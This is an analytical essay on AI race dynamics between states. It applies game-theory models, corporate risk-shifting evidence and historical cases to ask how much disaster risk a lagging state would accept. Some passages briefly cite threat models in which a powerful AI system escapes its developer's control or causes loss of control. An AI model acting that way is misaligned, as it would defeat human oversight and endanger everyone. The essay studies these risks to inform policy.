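These studies of war do not show that American or Chinese leaders believe their own survival depends on AI. Evidence that they do would have to come from the leaders' own deliberations, like the German records from 1917. A speech about the importance of winning would not be enough, because a leader can think the race matters enormously to the country without expecting to lose office over it.

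### Harm that falls on other countries

A state that causes a worldwide disaster suffers only part of the harm. Suppose a risky course has a probability q of causing a disaster, the total harm to the world would be H, and the state would bear a share s of it. The expected costs are

Cost to the world = qH

Cost to the state = sqH

If q is 10%, H is 1,000 and s is one fifth, the expected harm is 100 for the world but only 20 for the state. A government that ignored harm to foreigners would take the risk for any advantage worth more than 20. Economists call the other 80 an externality, because it falls on people who have no part in the decision. It gives the state less reason to avoid the risk, much as a factory has less reason to limit its smoke if the smoke blows over the border.

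A state that bears only a fixed share of the harm from a disaster has less reason to avoid risk, but that doesn't give it a reason to prefer more variance. Suppose it could replace a 10% chance of a disaster that does harm of 1,000 with a 5% chance of one that does harm of 2,000. The average harm to the world would still be 100 and the state's average loss would still be 20, so the state would have no reason to prefer the rarer, larger disaster. If something capped the state's losses at 100, it would prefer the larger disaster, because its expected loss would be 5 instead of 10. The cap makes the state's payoff convex because its losses stop growing once they reach 100, whereas with a fixed share they keep growing in proportion to the harm.

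A bend does appear in the state's payoffs if it keeps all the gains from a bet but passes on part of the losses. If it passes on half, an even chance of gaining or losing 30 becomes an even chance of gaining 30 or losing 15, for an average gain of 7.5. This is a weaker protection than a bank's owners have, and it isn't enough to justify the bet when the losses are large. If the total loss would be 80, the state would bear 40 and lose 5 on average, so it declines. The bend is also at the point where the state breaks even on the bet, wherever it stands in the race, so the leader has as much reason to gamble as the laggard. Passing on losses may help explain why both rivals would take too many risks with AI, but not why falling behind would make one of them take more.

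The discount also matters less in the worst cases. If a disaster killed everyone in the world, only about 4% of the dead would be American, but they would include every American. Even a government that cared only about its own citizens would count that as the largest possible loss.

### When defeat would end the state

A more direct substitute for limited liability would exist if defeat in the race meant the end of the state as an independent power. Suppose a government cares only about independence and expects to lose it if the rival wins. A failed gamble would then be no worse for the government than defeat, however much damage it did, so any course with some chance of keeping the state independent would look better than certain defeat. The government's possible losses would be limited, like those of the bank's owners, even though no creditors are involved.

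This reasoning holds only if a state's people have nothing to lose beyond its independence. Poland's neighbours divided up the last of its territory in 1795, and it became a state again in 1918 because there were still Poles to rebuild it. Germany and Japan surrendered in 1945 and were occupied, yet within a generation Japan and the western part of Germany were among the richest countries in the world. Defeat has also brought massacre and enslavement, so nobody can be sure that losing will be tolerable, but populations survive most defeats. Some of the disasters that people fear from AI would be worse than defeat, because the population would not survive them.

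Leaders may also confuse the end of their regime with the end of their country. Bethmann Hollweg said that Germany's existence was at stake in the submarine campaign. Germany lost the war and survived, but the monarchy he served fell. The historian Hans Gatzke, whom Goemans and Fey quote, wrote that most of those who benefited from the monarchy faced at least as serious a threat from losing their privileges as from military defeat. When a government says that losing would end the nation, it may mean the end of its own rule, and in that case the floor on losses comes from the leader's personal stake.

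Even a government that sincerely fears for the nation may care about losses worse than defeat. It might think life under a foreign power was nearly worthless but still better than extinction. Its losses would then have no true floor, and its willingness to gamble would depend on how bad it thought defeat was and how likely the gamble was to end in disaster.

### Firms that could gamble but don't

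Finding a limit on a state's losses would not be enough to predict that it will gamble, since many firms with limited liability don't. The distressed American banks became more cautious, and other companies in trouble often reduce their risks too.

American company pension funds offer a good test of whether failing companies gamble when others would bear much of the loss. Rauh (2009), in *Risk Shifting versus Risk Management*, found that companies with poorly funded plans and weak credit ratings put more of the money into safe assets such as government debt and cash, while those with well-funded plans and strong ratings invested more heavily in shares. The same pattern appeared when he followed individual companies over time. They did this even though a failing company has a reason to put its fund into shares. A company that promises its workers fixed pensions has to make up any shortfall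 in the fund, so it has less to pay in if the shares rise. If they fall and the company goes bankrupt, a federal insurer takes over most of the promises, and the insurer and the workers bear much of the loss. Rauh concludes that the wish to avoid costly financial distress explains considerably more of the variation in how companies invest their pension funds than the incentive to shift risk onto others does.

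Oil and gas companies have an even clearer choice between safe and risky investments. They can drill development wells in known fields or exploratory wells in search of new ones. Gilje (2016), in *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?*, studied 184 American companies and found that 26.4% of their exploratory wells failed, compared with 4.3% of their development wells. A successful exploratory well can rescue a company within months, so gambling for resurrection could plausibly work in this industry.

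Companies explored less as their debts grew. On average, they spent 32% of their investment on the riskier kind of project. When a company was among the most indebted quarter of the sample, that share was lower by 21.6% of the average, or about 7 percentage points. In the year before a bankruptcy, it was lower by 23.8% of the average, although the sample contains only 16 bankruptcies.

Companies might have borrowed more because they were already planning safer investments, which would produce the same pattern. To rule this out, Gilje looked at the unexpected collapses in oil and gas prices in 1998 and 2008. He compared companies that had similar debts before each collapse but held different mixes of oil and gas, so the fall in prices hurt some much more than others. The estimated probability of default rose from 3% to 44% among the harder-hit companies and from 4% to 18% among the others.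 In the 2015 version of the paper, the harder-hit companies cut their risk-taking, relative to the others, by about three quarters of the average level.

The cuts were most common among companies with short-term debts, large bank loans and strict conditions attached to those loans. The banks could demand repayment or renegotiate if a company's finances deteriorated, and this may have been enough to curb exploration even though they did not forbid it. A state has no lender in that position. Its legislature or its allies might restrain it, but only if they knew what it was doing. If outside supervision keeps distressed companies careful, their caution may be little evidence of how a government that can develop AI in secret would behave.

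*Do Nonfinancial Firms Use Financial Assets to Risk-Shift?* (Chen and Duchin) supports this worry with evidence from oil companies after prices fell in 2014. Those with heavy debts bought many more risky financial assets, such as shares and mortgage-backed securities, but did not make riskier investments in their actual business. Lenders can see a new oil field more easily than a change in a portfolio, and their loan conditions restrict new fields more. Financial bets are also cheaper to make and pay off sooner. A 2008 study by Assaf Eisdorfer, which Gilje cites as contrary evidence, found that distressed companies invested more when markets were volatile, as the theory predicts. So some companies do gamble, perhaps mainly where their lenders are least able to stop them.

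Jensen and Meckling noted in 1976 that an owner who gets a reputation for cheating lenders will pay more to borrow later, so the temptation to cheat is weaker when the firm expects to borrow again. States usually have a similar reason for restraint, because they will need allies and trading partners after any particular contest is over. A government that believed the race for AGI would settle the balance of power permanently might care much less about its reputation afterwards, and so could lose one of the restraints that keep distressed firms from gambling.

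## How the value placed on losing sets the risk a laggard will accept

A state that believes AI will give the winner a decisive strategic advantage could expect to lose everything if its rival wins, which would leave it little reason to avoid a disaster. How much risk it should accept depends on how bad it thinks losing would be.

### The highest disaster risk worth accepting

On a scale where winning is worth 1 and a disaster is worth 0, the value of losing is L. Losing here means a safe defeat, in which the rival wins and its system causes no disaster. Losing is nearly as good as winning if L is 0.9, and no better than a disaster if L is 0.

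For the laggard one unit behind, an untested design raised the chance of winning from 15.9% to 30.9%. Call these chances p0 and p1, and suppose the design also has a probability q of causing a disaster. If the laggard plays safe, its expected score is

p0 + (1 − p0)L

If it gambles, it has better odds of winning but scores nothing if there is a disaster:

(1 − q) × [p1 + (1 − p1)L]

The gamble is worth taking as long as q is below

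1 − [p0 + (1 − p0)L] / [p1 + (1 − p1)L]

| Value of losing (L) | Score from playing safe | Score from gambling if there is no disaster | Highest disaster risk worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.159 | 0.309 | 49% |
| 0.5 | 0.579 | 0.654 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 0.916 | 0.931 | 1.6% |

Faced with the same gamble and the same chance of winning, one government would accept an almost even chance of disaster, while another would refuse a one-in-fifty risk.

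The laggard accepts less risk when L is higher because it then has more to lose from a disaster. When L is 0, the laggard scores 0 whether it loses or a disaster occurs, so a disaster leaves it worse off only if it would otherwise have won. That possibility is still enough to keep it from accepting a risk above 49%. When L is higher, a disaster also leaves it worse off if it would otherwise have lost, and losing is the most likely result of either course.

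A government can accept a large risk without holding an extreme view of defeat. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might tolerate a "double-digit risk of losing control" if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. In this example, a laggard would accept a 10% risk of disaster if it valued a safe defeat at about 0.54 or less.

The value of losing depends on all three outcomes, so a belief in a huge prize can lower it even if defeat gets no worse. Suppose a government puts disaster at −100, defeat at 0 and victory at 100. Defeat lies halfway between the other two, so L is 0.5. If the government comes to believe that victory is worth 900, L falls to 0.1, and the highest risk worth accepting rises from 11% to 36%. The same thing happens if victory stays at 100 and defeat falls to −80. The larger prize is a bigger jump in the payoff, like the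 bonus for the bank's owners, while the worse defeat brings the laggard closer to a floor. A belief that the winner will dominate everyone permanently could both raise the value of victory and lower the value of defeat.

The calculation also assumes that a win by the leader wouldn't cause a disaster. If the laggard thinks the leader's system has a 40% chance of causing one, a defeat it would otherwise value at 0.5 is worth only 0.3 on average, and the risk it will accept rises from 11% to 20%. Distrusting the leader's engineers therefore makes the laggard accept more risk, much as fearing the leader's intentions does. In Tan's model, the harm from a shared catastrophe cancels out of the rivals' decisions about when to move. Here it affects the laggard's decision, because the laggard can make a disaster less likely by playing safe.

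### A laggard that cuts safety but never wins

The calculation treats the leader's behaviour as fixed, but a leader can respond to a reckless rival. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety, builds its system first. The system works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.

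Winning is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0, and another team's safe victory is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity. On the scale used above, e is 1 − L. Enmity can be high because rivals hate each other or, as Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) point out in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, because the technology would shift power a great deal. Even bitter rivals would cut few corners in a race to build a new fighter jet, because losing would matter little. A government could therefore have high enmity towards a rival it doesn't hate, because it thinks first place is decisive.

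Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake it only by choosing a safety level just below s − D. Winning that way would be worth about s − D to the laggard, while staying second is worth (1 − e)s. Overtaking pays if

s − D > (1 − e)s, which means s > D/e

The leader therefore chooses D/e, the highest safety that does not tempt the laggard to overtake it. If D is larger than e, the leader can be completely safe. The laggard chooses (1 − e)D/e. This choice gives the laggard the same score as the leader, so the leader would lose first place if it chose any more safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues derive the laggard's formula as a special case of their model.

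With a lead of 0.3, the results are:

| Enmity (e) | Value of losing (L) | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 67% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 70% |

At an enmity of 1, the laggard takes no precautions because defeat and disaster are both worth nothing to it. If it won with such a system, a disaster would be certain. In this model the laggard never wins, and only the winner's system can cause a disaster, but the laggard's recklessness still matters because it forces the leader to cut safety to stay ahead.

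The race can be very dangerous even if the laggard still clearly prefers losing safely to a disaster. Raising enmity from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the chance of disaster by 27 percentage points, while raising it from 0.9 to 1, where losing is as bad as a disaster, adds only 3 more.

Those figures are for one particular lead. If two teams' capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% at an enmity of 1 and 42% at an enmity of 0.5. Adding a third team raises the 67% to 75%.

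Sharing the prize would reduce the danger by making defeat less bad. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) add to the model a promise by companies to give part of any enormous profits to good causes. Suppose enmity is 0.9, the winner gives away half the prize, and both sides value that half at 0.8 of its full worth, whoever wins. Winning is then worth 0.9 and losing 0.45, so losing is worth half as much as winning instead of a tenth, and the race runs as if enmity were 0.5. With a lead of 0.3, the chance of disaster falls from 67% to 40%.

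The promise works only if the loser believes it. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winning company might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings and break its commitment. The problem is worse for states, because no court could force a state that dominated all its rivals to share anything. A laggard that expects the winner to gain a decisive strategic advantage therefore has good reason to ignore the offer that would make losing tolerable.

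### Adding luck and a second source of disaster

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues keep the same payoffs but allow for luck. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, state 1 beats state 2 with probability

exp(m × k1) / [exp(m × k1) + exp(m × k2)]

Here m is decisiveness, or how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. A state that leads by 0.3 wins 57% of the time if m is 1, 82% if m is 5 and 95% if m is 10. As m grows without limit, the better performer always wins, and the model gives the same results as the earlier one.

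A race is decisive if the better performer reliably finishes first, whereas a decisive strategic advantage concerns what the winner gains. The two can vary separately, so the outcome of a race for total domination could be nearly random, and a race with a predictable winner could offer only a minor prize.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous because cutting safety improves a state's odds of winning by more. If two states are level and one cuts its safety by 0.1, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 52.5% when decisiveness (m) is 1, but to 73% when m is 10. When luck matters more, a laggard has some chance of winning without cutting safety, and a leader gains less by responding to a rival that cuts it.

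This model treats decisiveness as a fixed feature of the technology. In the one-unit example, though, the laggard chose a less predictable design, which is like choosing a lower m. If it could do that without making its system more dangerous, it might have less reason to cut safety. But an untested design may well be both less predictable and less safe, in which case the laggard has to accept both risks.

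Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a version in which the loser's system can cause harm, since states may test dangerous systems well before anyone wins. Overall safety is then a weighted average of the two states' choices. In the example above, the leader's safety is 0.6 and the laggard's is 0.3. If each counts equally and neither state changes its choice, the chance of disaster rises from 40% to 55%.

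The states would also change their choices, because each now has less influence over the total risk and so gains less by being careful. In the version where neither state knows its own capability, weighting the winner's and loser's safety equally cuts the level of safety they choose by 45% when enmity is 0.9, unless they were already completely safe. Some weak states become more careful, because their own systems can now turn a tolerable defeat into a disaster, but overall risk still rises. The race can become extremely dangerous even when enmity is fairly low if it is highly decisive or the loser's safety counts almost as much as the winner's.

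The risk a laggard takes depends on whether it knows how far behind it is. When capabilities are public, a state that is far behind has little reason to cut corners on safety, while two close rivals cut many. When each state knows only its own capability, the weakest states take the most risk because they can't see that they have already lost. Armstrong and colleagues found that public information is more dangerous than private information when enmity is high. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, where enmity is 0.9, this holds only when m is above about 6.

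The missile race of the 1950s illustrates the effect of hidden information. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built up quickly in response, but by 1961 it had discovered that the Soviet Union had 4 intercontinental missiles, compared with its own 40.

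The missile race shows that a state can act like a laggard while it is ahead, but it is weaker evidence that fear of losing drove the build-up. The United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so most of the expansion came after it learned it was ahead. Building more missiles also differs from using a technology before making it safe. The case was chosen to illustrate the model and doesn't test it.

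### When states can wait and learn

States in those two models make one choice about safety and then see who wins. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the model introduced at the start, they can also wait until they understand the technology better. The detailed results come from a draft that Stafford, Trager and Dafoe marked as preliminary in 2022, so its numbers are best treated as illustrations.

Each state's knowledge starts at one of three levels and may rise by one level each period. A state can wait, use the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. Using the most powerful version makes the state more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a disaster. At the third level, a state has mastered the technology and cannot cause a disaster.

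A disaster is worth −1 to both states, winning is worth 0 and losing is worth −e, where e is enmity. Adding 1 to each number gives the same scale as before, with 0 for a disaster, 1 for winning and 1 − e for losing. Enmity is always below 1, so a disaster is worse than losing.

In one example, enmity is 0.3, the leader is at the second level and the laggard is at the first. What they do depends on the chance that a state's most powerful version causes a disaster each time it uses it:

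- Below about 17%, both states use their most powerful version, whether they are ahead, behind or level.
- Between about 17% and 20%, the laggard can hold back while the leader uses a weaker version, although both use their most powerful version if the laggard catches up.
- Above about 20%, neither state need act while there is a gap, and both use a weaker version if they draw level.

These are the safest outcomes the model allows. At some levels of risk, the model also has a more dangerous equilibrium in which each state takes risks because it expects the other to.

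A simpler calculation shows roughly where the 17% comes from. Suppose the laggard is certain to lose if it waits, which is worth 0.7 at this level of enmity. If it acts, there is a 50% chance that its system does nothing useful and it loses anyway. Otherwise, it either wins or causes a disaster. With a disaster risk of q, acting is worth

(0.5 − q) × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85 − q

This is better than waiting if q is below 15%. The limit in the full model is a little higher, partly because waiting is worth less than 0.7 when the leader might itself cause a disaster. If enmity were 0.6, the simple calculation would give a limit of 30%.

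A small improvement in safety can therefore make the race more dangerous. If engineers reduced the risk from 18% to 16%, the laggard would start using a system it had not used before. But once the risk is low enough for both states to act in every position, further improvements make everyone safer.

A hostile and capable laggard can become less dangerous by catching up from the first level of knowledge to the second. At the first level, it can act only by using the most powerful version of its AI and accepting the risk. At the second, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better.

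Stafford and colleagues show that, under certain conditions on the other risks and the speed of learning, a gap is more dangerous than a tie only when the product of enmity and the chance that the early system settles the race is high enough. When this product is lower, the laggard waits, and catching up can make the race more dangerous. They find the same pattern when a disaster harms only the state that causes it, so the laggard's incentive to gamble does not depend on the disaster also harming its rival.

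### How far behind a laggard must be to give up

The models disagree about whether a close race is the most dangerous, largely because they give the laggard different options. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a laggard can always move faster by cutting safety, so the leader is safest when it is far ahead. The laggard gives up once the gap reaches the enmity, e, because winning from there would mean accepting a disaster risk of e, or 1 − L. The earlier formula gives the same limit for a gamble that turns certain defeat into certain victory. At an enmity of 0.5, the laggard gives up when it is 0.5 behind, while at an enmity of 1 it gives up only when dropping every precaution would still not be enough to win.

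Luck removes that sharp cut-off, because even a weak state has some chance of winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a laggard to compete less when it can see that the gap is large. They cite the many countries that joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty instead of racing for a bomb. North Korea, they argue, was a weak state whose enmity was high enough to make it try. But treaty members also received help with civilian nuclear power and risked retaliation if they built weapons, so their restraint may have had little to do with the size of the gap.

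In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard whose early system is too unlikely to work gives up at any level of enmity the model allows. Stafford and colleagues compare it to a runner who gives up when too far behind to win.

Racing to catch up doesn't always involve a gamble. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two companies whose shared risk depends only on how far the more advanced one has moved beyond what is safe. In the equilibria they focus on, the follower always develops at full speed, while the leader may pause. The follower adds no danger until it takes the lead, so it has no safety reason to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. If so, a laggard's speed would be poor evidence that it was taking reckless risks.

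The disaster-tolerance formula shows how the value of losing changes the point at which a laggard gives up. For a gamble that doubles the standard deviation of the final gap from 1 to 2, the highest disaster risks worth accepting are:

| Units behind | L = 0 | L = 0.5 | L = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8.6% | 2.7% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 48.6% | 11.5% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 85.7% | 11.7% | 1.5% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 2.2% | 0.3% |

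If the laggard values a safe defeat at 0.5 or 0.9, it accepts the most risk at a moderate distance behind and much less at four units behind. If it thinks defeat is as bad as a disaster, it accepts more risk the further it falls behind. At four units, it would accept almost any risk of disaster for a gamble that gives it even a 2.3% chance of winning if no disaster occurs. A very weak state normally has good reason to stay out of the race, but not if it believes defeat would leave it with nothing.

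## When a failed gamble costs more than losing the race

A state that gambles on an unsafe AI system could end up far worse off than one that accepts second place. Its people would probably survive losing the race, even if their government says defeat would leave it with nothing, but an AI disaster might kill them. This is the most serious objection to comparing a losing state with a failing bank, whose owners can ignore how badly a bet might go. The worse the possible disaster, the more reason a state has to hold back.

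American physicists faced a similar choice when they considered whether the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. One of them, Arthur Compton, said it would be "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes this as an extreme position. Most governments would probably agree that extinction is worse than defeat. Whether a laggard should gamble depends on how much worse extinction is and how likely the gamble is to cause it.

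### How bad a disaster has to be

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate when the fear of disaster should stop a state that is behind from racing. Their preprint, not yet peer-reviewed, models two states developing superintelligence, an AI system that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every economically important field. Each state chooses to race or pause. A pause is temporary, and a state that pauses to make its system safe can still win. A racing state moves faster, but if it wins, its system has a 15% chance of causing a disaster for both sides. This rough figure is based on surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers put the chance of such a disaster at 10% or more.

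Winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth 1 − W, and a disaster is worth −C. If the leader pauses, the laggard should pause too when

C ≥ [W / (1 − s)] × (1 − e^−B) × P − 1

The symbols have the following meanings:

- C is the cost of a disaster, measured against the value of a safe win.
- W is the winner's advantage, from 0 if losing is as good as winning to 1 if the winner takes everything.
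- s is the chance that a racing state's system is safe if it wins, which is 0.85.
- P is the leader's chance of winning if both states pause. It equals 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is the gap in capability and σ is the uncertainty.
- B is the boost from racing, (1 − s)/σ.
- e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. (It is not enmity here.)

Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence. But in their formulas one of the two states always wins, so σ measures how much luck affects which one wins.

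Suppose the winner takes everything, the uncertainty is 0.1 and the laggard is 0.3 behind. The laggard wins 4.7% of the time if both states pause, and 18.2% of the time if it races while the leader pauses. By the formula, it will race unless the gap between defeat and disaster is at least about 3.9 times the gap between victory and defeat. A state may therefore gamble even when disaster would be worse than defeat, if the prize is large enough.

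The limit falls quickly as losing becomes more tolerable. When W is 0.5, the laggard pauses if C is above about 1.5. When W is below about 0.2, it pauses even if a disaster does no harm beyond losing the prize. The bank's floor reappears when W is 1 and C is 0, because defeat and disaster are then both worth 0. In that case, racing is worth 0.155 to the laggard and pausing is worth 0.047.

Roussel and colleagues present a disaster that can cost more than the prize as a departure from earlier race models, but this is mostly a change of scale. If a disaster is 0 and winning is 1, the value of losing is

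L = 1 − W / (1 + C)

In this example, L is about 0.80 for every combination of W and C that leaves the laggard undecided. The laggard races if it values a safe defeat at less than that. A worse disaster raises L toward 1, and belief in a decisive strategic advantage brings it back down.

Without a floor, the laggard also cares about the size of the gamble. In this model, extra risk buys an equal amount of speed, so a laggard that accepts a 30% risk instead of 15% closes the whole gap of 0.3 and wins half the time. With W at 1 and the leader pausing, its expected payoffs are:

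| Cost of a disaster (C) | Pause | Race with a 15% risk | Race with a 30% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.07 | −0.10 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.02 | −0.40 |

A laggard with a floor prefers the larger gamble. As disasters get worse, it switches to the smaller one and eventually to pausing.

### When only the laggard races

Depending on the gap and the cost of a disaster, Roussel and colleagues find four possible situations, which they call worlds:

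- In Safe Harmony, both states pause.
- In Preemption, both race, because each fears the other's first-mover advantage more than a disaster.
- In Trust, each state will pause if it expects the other to, but will race if it doesn't.
- In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races.

Subversion comes closest to a losing state's gamble. At a gap of 0.3, the leader has a 95.3% chance of winning if both states pause. If the laggard races, the leader's chance falls to 81.8%. The leader could restore it to 95.3% by racing too, but its own system would carry a 15% risk of disaster, so it prefers to pause. The laggard has much less to protect. If C and W are both 1, both states race when the gap is smaller than about 0.22, and only the laggard races when it is larger.

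The chance of a disaster is 2.7% when only the laggard races, compared with 15% when two equal states both race. The risk is lower because the laggard's system causes a disaster only if the laggard wins, and it usually loses.

The model's result depends heavily on that assumption. Recklessness leaves the laggard no worse off when it loses, so it is effectively protected against the most likely result of its gamble. Players who fell behind in the AI race experiment had the same protection.

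With W at 1, a state facing an equal rival that has paused stops racing when C is above 1.6. A state 0.3 behind stops only when C is above 3.9, and one much further behind stops at about 4.2. The further behind a state is, the less likely it is to win and suffer the disaster, so it tolerates a worse one. Racing has no other downside in this model, so even a state with almost no chance of winning can gain by racing, but the gain is very small. At a C of 1, racing adds 0.08 to the laggard's expected payoff at a gap of 0.3, but only 0.005 at a gap of 0.6. Even a modest bill for chips and electricity would be enough to make the weaker laggard stop.

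If a racing state's system has a 15% chance of causing a disaster whether or not that state wins, the laggard's limit falls from 3.9 to about 0.7, while the limit for two equal states falls only from 1.6 to 1.3. With this risk, being behind makes a state less willing to race, because it takes the full risk for a smaller improvement in its chances of winning. If W is 0.5, the laggard doesn't race at all.

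This model supports the idea that losing encourages gambling only under the assumption that a losing state's own system can't hurt it. That assumption would be reasonable if all the danger came from the final system that wins the race. It seems less reasonable for a laggard that uses an unsafe system to catch up. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a state might keep developing its own system after losing, which would change both the risk and the states' choices.

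### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only because it expects the other to. If racing risks a large enough disaster, a prisoner's dilemma can become a trust dilemma.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, show where the change happens. Their report for RAND, an American research organisation, models two identical countries that choose between steady and accelerated development of AGI. The first to succeed receives A and the other receives B. If either country accelerates, both pay a shared cost c, whichever of them wins. Two countries that make the same choice have equal chances, but a country that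 develops steadily against an accelerating rival wins only with probability x, which is less than half. The situation is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

The left-hand side is what a country gains by accelerating alone. If A is 100, B is 20 and accelerating alone raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 82%, the gain is about 25. Both countries accelerate if the shared cost is below 25. Above that, they can hold back as long as each trusts the other to do the same.

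Abraham and colleagues don't model a laggard, but their condition is easy to adapt to one. If accelerating raises a country's chance of winning from 4.7% to 18.2%, as it does for the laggard above, the gain is only about 11. A shared cost of 15 would stop the laggard from accelerating alone but would not stop two equal rivals. This model also suggests that a state well behind has less reason to gamble than one that is level, because it bears the shared cost even when it loses.

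Their report also considers a longer race in which AGI may arrive in any round and the countries earn returns from ordinary AI in the meantime. Suppose the shared cost is 20, so that accelerating alone still has a net gain of about 5. If the chance that AGI arrives is 10% each round, both countries can hold back as long as steady development earns each of them at least 0.6 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50%, that advantage must be about 5. A government that thinks AGI is close will therefore be harder to restrain, because ordinary returns matter less to it.

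Katzke and Futerman argue that the race is a trust dilemma because the prize is so large. A system that could overpower a superpower's armed forces would threaten its own developer if it escaped control. Gaining such a decisive strategic advantage would also probably require AI to improve extremely quickly, leaving little time to develop ways of controlling it. A government that believes in this advantage should therefore raise its estimates of both the prize and the danger. In Roussel and colleagues' terms, a government that raises W from 0.5 to 1 becomes willing to accept a disaster costing 3.9 instead of 1.5. The belief makes it more cautious only if its estimate of C, or of the chance of disaster, rises enough to outweigh this.

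In a trust dilemma, a state can have good reason to hold back without being sure that its rival will. In Katzke and Futerman's example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets 0. (Their printed table swaps these last two payoffs, which doesn't fit the dilemma they describe.) A state should then hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do so is above 11%. Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspections could work even if they were far from perfect. The threshold is higher when the payoffs favour holding back less. It is 48% for two equal states in the model of Roussel and colleagues, with W at 1 and C at 3.

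Holding back also means different things in the two papers. Roussel and colleagues consider a pause, after which the leader will probably win. Katzke and Futerman want an agreement under which nobody builds superintelligence, so the laggard wouldn't lose. With a 15% risk, racing against a paused leader is worth at most 0.16 to the laggard. If it valued the present balance of power at even 0.2, it would prefer a lasting ban. A laggard that refuses to pause might therefore still accept a ban if it believed the leader would keep to it.

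Katzke and Futerman suggest that a state about to lose the race might take a different gamble and attack the leader's data centres and chip factories with cyberweapons or conventional weapons, hoping to keep the war limited. They cite a war game on AI races in which states that came second regularly ended up in direct military conflict. Such an attack could escalate to nuclear war, so it too could leave the state far worse off than losing the race.

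*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), the second RAND paper, is more pessimistic. It begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but each state's best choice is to sabotage the other. AI "wonder weapons", repeated play and the possibility of preemptive strikes all make the competition worse. Abraham and colleagues found that repeated play could help states cooperate, so its effect depends on which game is repeated. But Root finds that cooperation could become possible once the model includes accumulating risks such as misuse and loss of control.

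Disaster matters in all of these models. In most of them, fear of a bad enough disaster can restrain a state, at least when it trusts its rival, but the models differ on how bad the disaster must be.

### Whether the disaster cancels out

Tan uses real options theory to argue that even the threat of extinction can't restrain rivals. This theory treats an irreversible investment as an option and puts a value on being able to wait. Uncertainty normally makes waiting more valuable, but Tan argues that it no longer does so when a rival could cause the same catastrophe.

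Suppose AGI is worth V to the first state to deploy it and nothing to the other. It costs I to deploy, it is safe with probability π, and otherwise it causes a disaster that costs each state D. The expected payoffs are

First to deploy: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Other state: −(1 − π)D

If V is 100, I is 10, π is 80% and D is 1,000, the state that deploys first expects a payoff of −130 and the other expects −200, so deploying first is better by 70. If D doubles, the payoffs fall to −330 and −400, but the difference is still 70. The loss from a disaster cancels out because both states suffer it whichever one deploys first.

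Tan calls the range in which a state deploys first despite expecting a loss the "suicide region". With these numbers, it covers any prize between 12.5 and 262.5. Doubling the damage from a disaster raises the upper limit to 512.5 and leaves the lower one unchanged. A worse disaster therefore doesn't slow the race, but widens the range of prizes for which states race at an expected loss.

The arithmetic is correct, but it compares deploying first only with letting the rival deploy first. Neither state might deploy for now, which would be worth 0 in this example. If r is the chance that the rival deploys while this state waits, waiting is worth −200r. Deploying is worth −130, so it is better only if r is above 65%. If D is 2,000, r must be above 82.5%. The disaster cancels out completely only if the rival is certain to deploy. Otherwise, a worse disaster gives a state more reason to wait.

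Abraham and colleagues let both countries decide whether to race, while Tan assumes that the race has already begun and the rival will speed up by default. In Tan's model, AI also becomes safer the longer states spend on research, so if both waited, they would face a smaller risk later.

The model is even less persuasive about a laggard, because its two states are equally likely to build a safe system. A state that is behind and rushing would usually be less likely to. Tan gives a formula for unequal safety, in which the advantage of deploying first is

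πself × V − I + D × (πself − πrival)

Suppose the laggard's system is 50% likely to be safe and the leader's is 80% likely. With the same payoffs as before, the laggard's advantage from deploying first is 50 − 10 − 300, or −260. It would do much better to let the leader win, and should deploy first only if the loss from a disaster would be less than about 133. When the laggard knows its own system is the more dangerous one, the disaster no longer cancels out of the comparison and becomes a strong reason for restraint.

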